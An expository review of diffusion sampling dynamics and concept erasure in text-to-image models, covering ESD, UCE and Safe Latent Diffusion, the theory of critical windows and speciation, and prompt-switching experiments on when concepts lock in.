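# When concepts form during diffusion sampling, and how timing affects their erasure

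## How a diffusion model turns noise into an image, and how concepts are erased from it

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by gradually removing the noise, usually over a few dozen steps. Text-to-image models also take a written prompt, which steers the process towards an image that matches it. The most studied is Stable Diffusion, whose makers publicly released its code and weights. Developers train these models on huge collections of images from the web, so the models can reproduce a living painter's style, a real person's face or pornography, sometimes even when the prompt doesn't mention them. Concept erasure tries to remove one such concept from a trained model without affecting its other abilities.

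An alternative is to retrain the model on cleaner data, but this takes a lot of compute and removes only some of the unwanted content. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 this way took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

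*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses "concept" broadly, to cover objects such as the Eiffel Tower, visual styles, abstractions such as freedom, and sensitive categories such as violence. There is no particular reason to expect all of these to form at the same point in sampling, and an erasure method that acts at the wrong point may fail to remove the concept.

### Adding noise and removing it

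Training starts from finished pictures and spoils them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, write the recipe as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of the same size, and $t$ is the timestep, which indexes the noise level and usually runs from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise). Each timestep $s$ adds noise with a small variance $\beta_s$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta_s$ for every $s$ up to $t$. Because the squares of the two coefficients add up to one, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the signal share, or the fraction of the variance in $x_t$ that comes from the picture, when the picture has a variance of one.

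The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. Its loss is the squared error between the true and predicted noise, averaged over pictures, noise draws and timesteps, with every timestep equally likely. The network therefore uses the same weights at all noise levels, so an edit meant for one level can also change its predictions at others.

Subtracting the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescaling the result gives an estimate of the image. This estimate is poor when $x_t$ is very noisy. Lin and colleagues work out that when the input contains no signal, a perfectly trained model predicts the average of all images that fit the prompt. The sampler therefore moves only part of the way towards the estimate, to a slightly lower noise level, and runs the network again. Each update is one sampling step.

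Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process away from pixels to save computation. They first trained an autoencoder to shrink the image to a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent z. Noising and denoising happen on the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent back into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion works this way, so z replaces x in what follows.

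The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the words into vectors c. In Stable Diffusion 1 this encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. In each cross-attention layer every location in the partly denoised image produces a query, and every word produces a key $W_K c$ and a value $W_V c$. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

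where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Each location thus receives a mixture of the word values, weighted by how well its query matches the keys. Keys and values depend on the text alone and stay the same throughout sampling. The queries come from the latent, which changes at every step, so the word "truck" acts on shapeless noise at the first step and on a nearly finished truck at the last.

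Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised the usual way of strengthening the prompt's pull. They blank out the condition at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During sampling the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

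The first term is the unprompted prediction. The bracket is the condition direction, the change that the prompt makes to that prediction, and s is the guidance weight. With s = 1 the formula returns the plain prompted prediction; a common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, so s = 1 + w. Higher weights give images that fit the condition more clearly but vary less. Because the sampler applies the formula at each step, anyone who controls the sampler can change s or the bracket at only some steps.

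### What "early" means in numbers

Lin and colleagues give the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion:

$$\beta_t = \left(\sqrt{0.00085}\,(1-i) + \sqrt{0.012}\,i\right)^2,\qquad i=\frac{t-1}{999}$$

Multiplying out the factors $1-\beta_s$ yields the signal shares below. The step counts assume evenly spaced steps.

| Updates done, of 50 | Updates done, of 30 | Sampling elapsed | Timestep t | Signal share of variance | Signal coefficient $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ |
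|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 10 | 6 | 20% | 800 | 3.7% | 0.19 |
| 25 | 15 | 50% | 500 | 28% | 0.53 |
| 40 | 24 | 80% | 200 | 76% | 0.87 |

Halfway through sampling, nearly three quarters of the variance is still noise. The signal's share becomes larger than the noise's only near t = 355, when almost two thirds of the steps are done.

An image's overall brightness can be settled even while the signal share is tiny. Even at t = 1,000, the schedule leaves half a percent of the variance as signal, and Lin and colleagues traced a visible defect to that remnant. It carries the lowest-frequency information, such as the mean of each channel, and the network learned during training to rely on it. Sampling starts from pure noise with a mean of zero, so the model produces pictures of medium brightness, even for a prompt such as "solid black background".

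Papers also differ in which direction they count time. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers sampling away from unsafe content, does nothing during an initial warm-up. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, define this warm-up as "t < δ" and recommend a δ between 5 and 20 for runs of about 50 steps. Their t counts up from noise, so with δ = 10 the method does nothing for the first ten updates and begins at timestep 800, a fifth of the way through, when the signal share is 3.7%. A reader who mistook their t for the usual noise index would conclude that the method works through almost the whole run and stops just before the end.

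Ho and Salimans's sampling loop also counts up from noise. *Realiz3D* (2026) counts t down from T and calls the region near T "early timesteps". In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), t is the amount of noise added to an existing image before denoising it again, so a small t corresponds to the end of sampling. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) labels the first denoising update 0 and reports one result "after just 5 steps" of 30, which is roughly t = 830 and a signal share just under 3%. To avoid confusion, it helps to count sampling steps from the start, with step 0 on pure noise, and to reserve "timestep" for the noise index, so that "early" always means high noise.

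The timestep that a given step number corresponds to depends on the sampler's rule for picking timesteps. Lin and colleagues list three such rules. With ten steps, the first update falls at t = 1,000 under two of them and at t = 901 under the third. With thirty or fifty steps, the gap shrinks to a few dozen timesteps or fewer, so a boundary that a paper reports to the nearest step is precise only to within that gap.

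### The coarse-to-fine picture

A diffusion model is usually said to settle coarse features first and fine ones later. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) described sampling as progressive decoding, and found that most of the information needed to store an image exactly goes into details too slight to notice. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) reported that the model's running estimate of the image has a rough outline from the first step and gains finer details afterwards. Realiz3D says that low-frequency structure is set at high noise and high-frequency detail at low noise. Mola and colleagues go further and assign "semantic alignment", the match between picture and prompt, to the early steps too. This claim needs its own evidence, because a concept can depend on fine detail as well as coarse structure. A painter's style includes both palette and brushwork,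 and a face is a small region whose identity depends on fine proportions. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* offers some support, since adding a little noise and then denoising changes only local features of an image, while at one characteristic noise level the class of the image changes suddenly. If concepts in general form from coarse to fine, objects should settle before styles, and lock-in, the point after which a changed prompt no longer changes the concept, should come at a predictable place for each.

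### Three families of eraser

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form weight edits and interventions during sampling. Other groupings include the split between guidance-based and attention-based fine-tuning in *Erased but Recoverable* (2026). Kim and Qi's division is more useful for questions of timing because the three types of method differ in how much control they give over when the erasure acts.

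**Fine-tuning.** The reference method is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues. It starts from a wish about probabilities: the new model should produce an image x less often the more strongly the old model associates x with the target concept c,

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and translating it into noise predictions turns the wish into a regression target. Written out as a loss, it is

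$$L_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)]\Big)\right\|^2$$

The bracketed term is the condition direction from the guidance formula, but here it is subtracted. Training needs no images, because the model being edited generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then makes one prediction with the name and one without. Each update changes the edited model's weights to bring its prediction closer to the formula's combination of these two, and training takes a thousand updates.

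If the edited model hits its target exactly and its unprompted prediction has not changed, the guidance formula gives the unprompted prediction minus $s\eta$ times the old condition direction. With $\eta$ = 1, prompting with the concept's name steers sampling away from the concept as strongly as it used to steer toward it. The loss doesn't single out any range of t, so the model is trained to make this reversal at every noise level. Later methods keep a similar loss but restrict t to a window.

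Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues choose which weights to train based on the type of concept. For artistic styles, they tune only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), so that the edit depends on the artist's name. For nudity and objects, they tune the remaining layers (ESD-u), because the concept should be removed even if the prompt never names it. They used ESD-u to remove ten object classes one at a time. On average, a classifier's recognition rate fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the nine other classes. Erasing churches lowered their recognition rate only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edited model removed the crosses but kept the buildings.

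A similar method replaces the concept instead of steering the model away from it. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) train the model so that its prediction for "Grumpy Cat" matches its prediction for "cat", a broader anchor concept. This takes about five minutes. Both kinds of fine-tuning can erase a concept strongly, but *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out that they usually need separate optimisation for each concept, and that extra loss terms encourage the model to preserve everything else but don't guarantee this.

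**Closed-form edits.** Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, skips training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn word vectors into keys and values. For a set E of concepts to edit and a set P to preserve, they look for the matrix W that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_i^{*}\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\mathrm{old}}c_j\|^2$$

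The first sum makes the artist's name produce the keys and values of a substitute $c_i^{*}$, such as "art"; for nudity the substitute is the empty prompt. The second sum penalizes changes to the keys and values of other concepts. This least-squares problem has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute. Removing 100 artists at once caused little loss of quality, but the model broke down by 500. UCE works on any generator with linear cross-attention projections, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for newer systems. The edited matrices don't depend on t, so they produce the same altered keys and values at every step, and the method has no time window to adjust.

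**Steering during sampling.** Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the guidance formula. Alongside the user's prompt p it keeps a fixed text S that lists unwanted content ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on), and at each step the sampler computes

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

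The factor $\mu$ works element by element and is zero wherever the user's prompt is not pulling the latent towards the unwanted text. The full version also adds momentum, which carries over part of the correction from earlier steps. An explicit setting, the warm-up δ, controls when the correction starts. Schramowski and colleagues tested four configurations, with warm-ups of 15, 10, 7 and 0 steps, and the share of inappropriate images fell from 39% without the method to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% respectively. The shorter warm-ups came with stronger steering, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop came from starting earlier. The practical weakness of this family of methods is that anyone who has the weights can delete the extra term.

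### How researchers score an eraser

Most tests of erasure generate images from N prompts, use a classifier to decide whether each image shows the target concept, and report the fraction that do. Kim and Qi call this fraction the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because lower is better. When an attacker has optimised the prompts to bring the concept back, the fraction is called the attack success rate. Some attacks, such as UnlearnDiffAtk, need access to the diffusion model itself, while others, such as Ring-A-Bell, search only in the text encoder's space. A low attack success rate shows resistance only to the attack used, and only for the model as it was when tested. *Erased but Recoverable* observes that existing methods largely overlook whether the erasure survives later fine-tuning.

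Nudity erasure is usually measured by running NudeNet, a classifier that detects exposed body parts, on images generated from the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users. ESD-u reduced the number of detections on these prompts from 796 to 134. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as sexually explicit, while the ESD figures cover a wider range of body parts, so the two papers' results can't be compared directly.

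The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text, as the similarity of their vectors in CLIP's shared space. A low score against the name of the erased concept means successful erasure, while a high score against ordinary captions, commonly from the COCO collection of everyday photographs, means that the model still follows prompts. Papers report the score in different units. Unedited Stable Diffusion scores 0.1592 in the ESD paper and 31.32 in the UCE paper, and Schramowski and colleagues report a distance of 0.75, where lower is better.

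FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the mean and covariance of those features. A lower FID means that the generated images, as a group, more closely resemble real ones. On 30,000 COCO captions, unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.50 and ESD-u scores slightly better, at 13.68, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity. Small differences deserve little weight, because two measurements of the same model can differ by much more. Safe Latent Diffusion's developers published an FID of 18.76 for its strongest setting, while Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues measured 25.29.

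## Theory: why a feature is decided within a narrow range of noise levels

Sampling changes the latent a little at every step, but some properties of an image, such as whether it shows a cat or a dog, seem to settle within a few steps. Mathematicians and physicists have tried to explain why, mostly for simplified data and models that sample without a prompt. Their methods differ, but in most of them the noise level at which a feature settles depends on how far apart the alternatives are.

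### What the theorem on critical windows proves

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, analyse what happens when noise is added to a finished image up to some level and a diffusion model then denoises it. Suppose the image shows a brown cat. After a little noise, the model returns a brown cat. After more noise, it may return a cat of another colour, and after enough noise, it can return anything. The middle levels, where the image remains a cat but its colour may change, form a critical window. Sampling passes through the same levels from high noise to low, so inside the window the output is already bound to be a cat, but its colour is not yet decided.

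To make this exact, Li and Chen treat the data as a mixture of components, each a cluster of similar images. Let "init" stand for the brown cats and "target" for all cats. A continuous time τ measures the noise, with signal coefficient $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}=e^{-\tau}$, so τ is 0 for a clean image and about 2.7 at the noisiest timestep of Stable Diffusion. For a small tolerance ε, the ends of the window are

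$$T_{\text{lower}}=\inf\{\tau:\mathrm{TV}(p_\tau^{\text{init}},p_\tau^{\text{target}})\le\epsilon\}$$

$$T_{\text{upper}}=\sup\{\tau:\mathrm{TV}(p_\tau^{i},p_\tau^{j})\ge 1-\epsilon^2/2\ \text{ for all } i\in\text{target},\ j\notin\text{target}\}$$

Here $p_\tau$ is the distribution of images after noising, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The theorem states that if τ lies between $T_{\text{lower}}$ and $T_{\text{upper}}$, noising images of brown cats and then denoising them gives almost exactly the distribution of all cats. Above $T_{\text{lower}}$, noised brown cats look like noised cats in general, so denoising can't recover the colour. Below $T_{\text{upper}}$, noised cats hardly overlap with anything else, so the model's prediction depends almost entirely on cat images and denoising produces a cat.

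The proof assumes a perfectly trained model and strongly log-concave components, which roughly means that each has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removes the condition on the shape of the components and an error term that grew with the number of dimensions. Its result also covers language models, where truncating a text takes the place of adding noise.

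$T_{\text{lower}}$ is not always smaller than $T_{\text{upper}}$. For Gaussian components of unit variance, Li and Chen show that $T_{\text{lower}}$ is about ln w + ln(1/ε), where w is the largest distance from a mean in the initial set to a mean in the target set. $T_{\text{upper}}$ is about ln Δ, minus a correction, where Δ is the smallest distance from a mean in the target set to a mean outside that set. A window therefore exists only if cats lie much closer to one another than to everything else.

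"Much closer" is a demanding condition. Li and Chen illustrate the theorem with four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. With ε = 0.1, their formulas guarantee that an image from the cluster at −14,900 returns to its own cluster for τ up to about 2.6, and to either member of its pair for τ between about 7.6 and 8.2. For the second range to exist, the distance between the pairs must be roughly 80 times the distance within each pair. Real concepts may not be nested this neatly, and computing the overlap directly works better for smaller distances.

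### Four clusters on Stable Diffusion's noise schedule

In a simple example, the data form four equally common clusters with means −15, −10, 10 and 15, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two negative clusters form one group and the two positive clusters the other. Noising multiplies every mean by the signal coefficient $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ but leaves each cluster's variance at $\bar\alpha\cdot1+(1-\bar\alpha)=1$. The distance between two noised means, in standard deviations, is therefore $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ times the original distance. Before noising, the nearest means in different groups are 20 apart, and the two means within each group are 5 apart.

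| Timestep t | Signal coefficient | Gap between groups | Gap between subgroups | Group predictable | Subgroup predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.068 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 80% | 57% |
| 800 | 0.193 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 98.6% | 69% |
| 500 | 0.527 | 10.5 | 2.6 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 200 | 0.869 | 17.4 | 4.3 | over 99.9% | 98.5% |

The last two columns give the accuracy of the best possible guess from the noised value, assuming for the subgroup that the group is known. They also show how predictable the sampler's final class is. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (Bozorgnia, 2026) shows that a perfect sampler that adds fresh noise at each step ends in each class with exactly the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to that class at the current point. At t = 800, a fifth of the way through sampling, the group is therefore almost certain, but the best guess of the subgroup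 is right only slightly more than two times in three. The subgroup reaches the same certainty as the group only near t = 200. These results stay the same in higher dimensions as long as the clusters differ only along this line.

The subgroup column rises gradually, so a "narrow" transition isn't necessarily abrupt. For two Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, Li and colleagues prove that the transition lies within a fixed distance of τ = ln‖μ‖, regardless of the number of dimensions. But with ε = 0.1 their bounds are 4.4 apart, and Stable Diffusion's whole schedule covers only 2.7. The theorem therefore gives a rough location for where a feature settles, but doesn't guarantee that it settles within a few of 50 steps.

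### Symmetry breaking and speciation

Physicists arrived at a similar picture by treating the sampler as a ball rolling on a landscape that changes as the noise falls. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023), the simplest dataset has two points, −1 and 1. At high noise the landscape is a single valley with its lowest point at zero, and random pushes to either side die away. When the signal coefficient passes $\sqrt{\sqrt2-1}\approx0.644$, the valley floor becomes a ridge with a new valley on each side. Small random pushes around that moment grow and determine which point the sampler reaches, while later pushes only move it around within its valley.

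If the earliest steps don't matter, a sampler should be able to skip them. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on models they trained on five small image datasets, starting from Gaussian noise at lower and lower timesteps. Image quality stayed roughly constant down to a threshold and then fell sharply. Skipping the early timesteps even helped when the sampler took few steps. With ten steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, FID improved from 43.35 to 28.77.

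Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, divide sampling into three regimes. At the start the latent behaves like pure noise. It then commits to a class, an event that they call speciation, and with a perfectly fitted network it finally collapses onto a single training image. To predict speciation they compare the spread between classes with the spread of the noise. If Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most, speciation occurs when

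$$\Lambda e^{-2\tau}=1$$

They tested this by making two copies of a partly denoised image and continuing to denoise each with independent noise. Copies that separate early end in the same class half the time, as expected by chance, while copies that separate late almost always do. On five datasets with two classes each, the shift from chance to near-certain agreement happened close to the predicted time.

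Two of these datasets isolate the effect of distance. Both consist of pandas and seashores from the image collection ImageNet, one at 16 by 16 pixels and the other at 32 by 32. With four times as many pixels, Λ rises from 3.05 to 12.11, and the predicted signal coefficient at speciation falls from 0.57 to 0.29. The choice between pandas and seashores is therefore settled at a higher noise level, and thus earlier in sampling, in the larger images.

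The moment of decision also depends on how researchers define it, even for the same data. For the points −1 and 1, the pull towards the centre reverses at 0.644, a value from Raya and Ambrogioni that Bozorgnia's formulas reproduce. The distribution of noised images does not split into two peaks until 0.707, about 50 timesteps later on Stable Diffusion's schedule. A deterministic sampler has no such moment, because it adds no fresh noise and the starting noise fixes the outcome.

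Real classes are also less symmetric than two mirrored points. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, studied pairs of clothing types from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, after reducing each image to 30 numbers. A second peak appeared beside the first, rather than one peak splitting evenly. For trousers and sneakers, which look very different, this happened at a noise standard deviation of 4.53, and the two peaks matched the two classes fairly well. For pullovers and coats, it happened at 2.60, and each peak contained both classes. Coats varied more among themselves than they differed from pullovers, so the first split did not separate the two classes, which shows that a named concept may not have its own decision point.

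### Hierarchical data and the forward-backward experiment

Mixtures leave out the way images are built from parts. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, model this with a tree. A class expands into s features, each of these into s smaller ones, and so on down to symbols that stand for pixels. There are v symbols at each level, and each can expand in m ways, so of all the groups of s symbols that could appear at one expansion, only a fraction $f=m/v^{s-1}$ is legal. That redundancy lets the best possible denoiser correct errors. Let p be its average belief in the correct symbol at one level. Then $a=p^s$ is its belief that a whole group of s symbols is correct, and $b=f(1-a)$ is roughly the belief left for groups that are legal but wrong. A share $k=(m-1)/(mv-1)$ of those wrong groups still stands for the right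 symbol one level up, so the belief there is approximately

$$p'=\frac{a+kb}{a+b}$$

The main simulation used v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and ten levels, so f = 0.25. Starting from a belief of 35% in the correct pixels and applying the formula ten times gives 97% for the correct class. Starting from 25% gives 3%, which is chance. The threshold is near 29%. A small change in noise near this threshold therefore determines whether the class survives, and the transition sharpens as the tree gets deeper. The transition exists only if sf is below 1, because otherwise errors spread upwards faster than the denoiser can correct them.

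Sclocchi and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with the forward-backward experiment, the same noising and denoising procedure that Li and Chen analyse. Their diffusion model took no prompt or class label. They passed each original and its new version through an image classifier and compared the two at every layer. Similarity in the final layer, which represents the class, dropped sharply about halfway up the noise scale. Similarity in the first layers, which respond to edges and textures, declined smoothly, and past the transition it was higher than in the later layers. In one example, a dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears.

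As noise increases, fine details start to change first, but some of them remain after the class has changed. This complicates the coarse-to-fine picture, in which noise should destroy fine details first. Sclocchi and colleagues show that simple mixture models can't reproduce this behavior. After erasure, a model might therefore switch to another class and still reuse visible parts of the target concept.

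The measured position of the transition varies with the method. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places it at 60 to 70% of the noise scale, using CLIP's image vectors instead of a classifier. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) repeats the experiment on enlarged crops and finds that the class disappears at lower noise for a small crop than for the full picture. The model was trained on full pictures, so some of that difference may come from its unfamiliarity with crops.

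Li and Chen ran the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and labelled the results with CLIP. They noised and denoised 250 generated pictures of cars on a 500-step schedule. The share that kept the original background fell by 25 percentage points between noising steps 480 and 490, or roughly t = 960 to 980. The car's colour changed mainly between t = 900 and 940. In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender fell from over 80% to about 50% between roughly t = 800 and 840. During sampling, therefore, the background settles first, then the car's colour, then the technician's gender, all within the first fifth of the run. The signal coefficient changes by only about a tenth over the steps where the background changes, and two overlapping Gaussians would lose only a few percentage points of agreement over that range. The order fits the mixture theory, but the abruptness needs another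 explanation, perhaps the error correction in Sclocchi and colleagues' tree.

### What this predicts for erasure

Together, these papers suggest that the time at which a concept is decided should depend on how far the concept is from whatever would appear in its place. Whether it is an object or a style should affect the timing only through that distance. This is a prediction, because none of the papers tests an eraser.

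In the Gaussian example, suppose a choice is well under way once the noised means are two standard deviations apart, when two copies agree 77.5% of the time. Clusters 20 apart in the clean data reach this point near t = 930, those 10 apart near t = 790, and those 5 apart near t = 600. In a run of 50 updates, these times come after about 4, 10 and 20 updates.

The replacement therefore matters as much as the target. Turning Grumpy Cat into an ordinary cat is a small change, so it should remain possible until fairly late, while turning the same cat into a truck should require action near the start. Some face swaps could likewise be decided well before others. If a concept changes every affected cell of the latent by a similar amount, the distance also grows with the square root of the area, so a face that fills the frame should be decided earlier than the same face in a crowd.

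An eraser can therefore fail by stopping too early or starting too late. If it stops before sampling settles on either the target or a close alternative, the later, unedited steps can still produce the target. If it starts after that point, it has to remove something already in the latent. A model that resumes from a partly denoised image faces the same problem.

### What the theory leaves out

Almost all of these results describe sampling without a prompt. A prompt can be thought of as changing how common each cluster is, and Bozorgnia's analysis of two points suggests the effect. When the points are equally likely, the second peak appears at a noise level of half the distance between them. When one point has a probability of 1%, its peak appears at about a quarter of the distance, which is later in sampling. A prompt that makes the target very likely could therefore delay when an alternative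 forms its own peak.

Strong guidance is harder to include because, at a weight of 7.5, the sampler no longer retraces the noising process, so its outcomes no longer match Bayes' rule. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that existing theories also lack a quantity that researchers can estimate in a trained model to track commitment to a class. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one candidate, the uncertainty about the class that remains once the noisy image is known.

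The theorems also assume a perfect network, but small errors can move the splitting point. For trousers and sneakers, Causin and Marta calculate that a 1% error in the critical direction can shift it by up to 10% in noise variance, while errors in other directions have almost no effect. They also trained six small networks on this pair, and two of them, with overall errors of 4.4% and 5.0%, never separated the classes. An eraser that changes the weights deliberately alters the network's predictions, so it may move the decision point as well as change the outcome.

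Li and Chen also note that their theorems require features that fall into discrete categories. Much of what people want to erase varies continuously, including colour, facial proportions and how closely a picture resembles a painter's work. As more noise is added, an orange car should turn red before it turns purple, and no single window describes that gradual change.

These experiments measure what an unmodified model does when it continues from a given point. They also don't test lock-in, which concerns whether changing the prompt at that point could still change the outcome. A strongly guided new prompt might pull the latent out of a class that it would otherwise have kept.

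## Changing the prompt partway through sampling

Researchers can test lock-in directly by starting sampling with one prompt, switching to another after some number of steps, and checking whether the finished image follows the second prompt. Switching later leaves fewer steps in which the second prompt can affect the image.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this idea to edit pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a deterministic sampler and fixed starting noise. When they replaced "a photo of person" with "a photo of person with smile" for the whole run, the model produced a different person. When they made the change after the first 30% of sampling, the model produced the same person smiling. They then optimised the mixture of the two prompts at each of the 50 steps. This worked for drawing styles,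 weather and facial expressions, but not for hats, earrings or hair colour, because adding these tended to change other things, such as the person's identity.

In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues at NVIDIA (2022) switched between two unrelated prompts during sampling. The second prompt had no visible effect when it covered only the last 7% of the steps. When it covered the last 30%, the image showed traces of both prompts, but the second prompt's lion and honey had already replaced the first prompt's lemur and cards. When it covered the last 60%, it overrode the first prompt. Their attention maps suggest that lock-in happens partly because the network attends strongly to the words at high noise but hardly at all at low noise, when the partly denoised image already shows most of the picture.

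*Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which switches prompts during sampling to mix two subjects, reports that the best switching step depends strongly on the prompts. A single pair of prompts therefore can't show when concepts form in general. Finding a pattern requires testing many concepts with many starting noises.

### The insertion success curve

Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, carried out the test on that scale. They call their method prompt-conditioned intervention. To find out how late a model can still make a person old, for example, they do the following:

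1. They write a base prompt, "a realistic photo of a person", and a concept prompt that adds only the target concept, "a realistic photo of an old person".
2. They start from random noise and denoise with the base prompt as far as a chosen timestep.
3. They switch to the concept prompt and let the model finish the image.
4. They ask a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, whether the person in the image is old.

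They repeat this for a switch at every step and for 100 random seeds, each of which gives a different starting noise. The share of "yes" answers is the concept insertion success, written C(τ). Here τ is the timestep divided by 1,000, so it falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. Two crossing times summarise each curve:

$$\tau_q=\min\{\tau: C(\tau)\ge q\},\qquad q=0.5\ \text{or}\ 0.7$$

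The 50% crossing is the latest point at which the switch still works half the time. A larger value means earlier lock-in. The difference between the 70% and 50% crossings shows how sharp the transition is. If each seed locks in abruptly at its own point, a gradual curve shows how widely those points are spread, not that any single image locks in gradually.

The test only makes sense if the base prompt doesn't produce the concept by itself. Models often add things the prompt doesn't mention, such as mountains in an unspecified landscape. Görgün and colleagues therefore discard the seeds whose base image already contains the concept. When too few remain, they also steer the base phase away from the concept with negative guidance, which reverses the usual guidance term. The first phase then opposes the concept instead of merely leaving it out, which could make later insertion harder and lock-in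 look earlier than in ordinary use.

Görgün and colleagues placed each concept in eight contexts, such as a river in a landscape and a river in a street, which gave about 800 descriptions. They tested five models: Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD 2.1), Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD 3.5), PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Rewording the base prompt in five ways shifted the curves slightly but kept their shape and order. With 100 seeds, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%. For a typical curve that climbs from 50% to 70% over six steps, the timing is therefore uncertain by about three steps either way. Averages over a whole category are steadier than curves for single concepts.

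### Which concepts lock in first

In all five models, style, time of day, weather, season and colour lock in first, and their transitions are sharp. Age and gender follow in the middle of sampling. Ethnicity stays open longer than either in SD 2.1 and SDXL. Accessories such as glasses lock in last among the human attributes, with these averages:

| Model | 50% crossing (τ) | Sampling elapsed | 70% crossing (τ) | Sampling elapsed |
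|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.62 | 38% |
| SD 2.1 | 0.46 | 54% | 0.58 | 42% |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 59% | 0.53 | 47% |

In a 50-step run of SD 2.1, switching the prompt after 21 steps adds the accessory about 70% of the time, and switching after 27 steps adds it about half of the time. In SD 3.5, physical traits become fixed much earlier than accessories, and a switch after 31% of the steps succeeds half of the time.

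This order fits the theory that a choice settles earlier when its alternatives are further apart. Snow or a sketch style changes nearly every part of the latent, while glasses change only a few cells. The order fits less well with the idea that coarse structure settles first and fine detail, including style, settles last. However, other ways of measuring timing do place style late.

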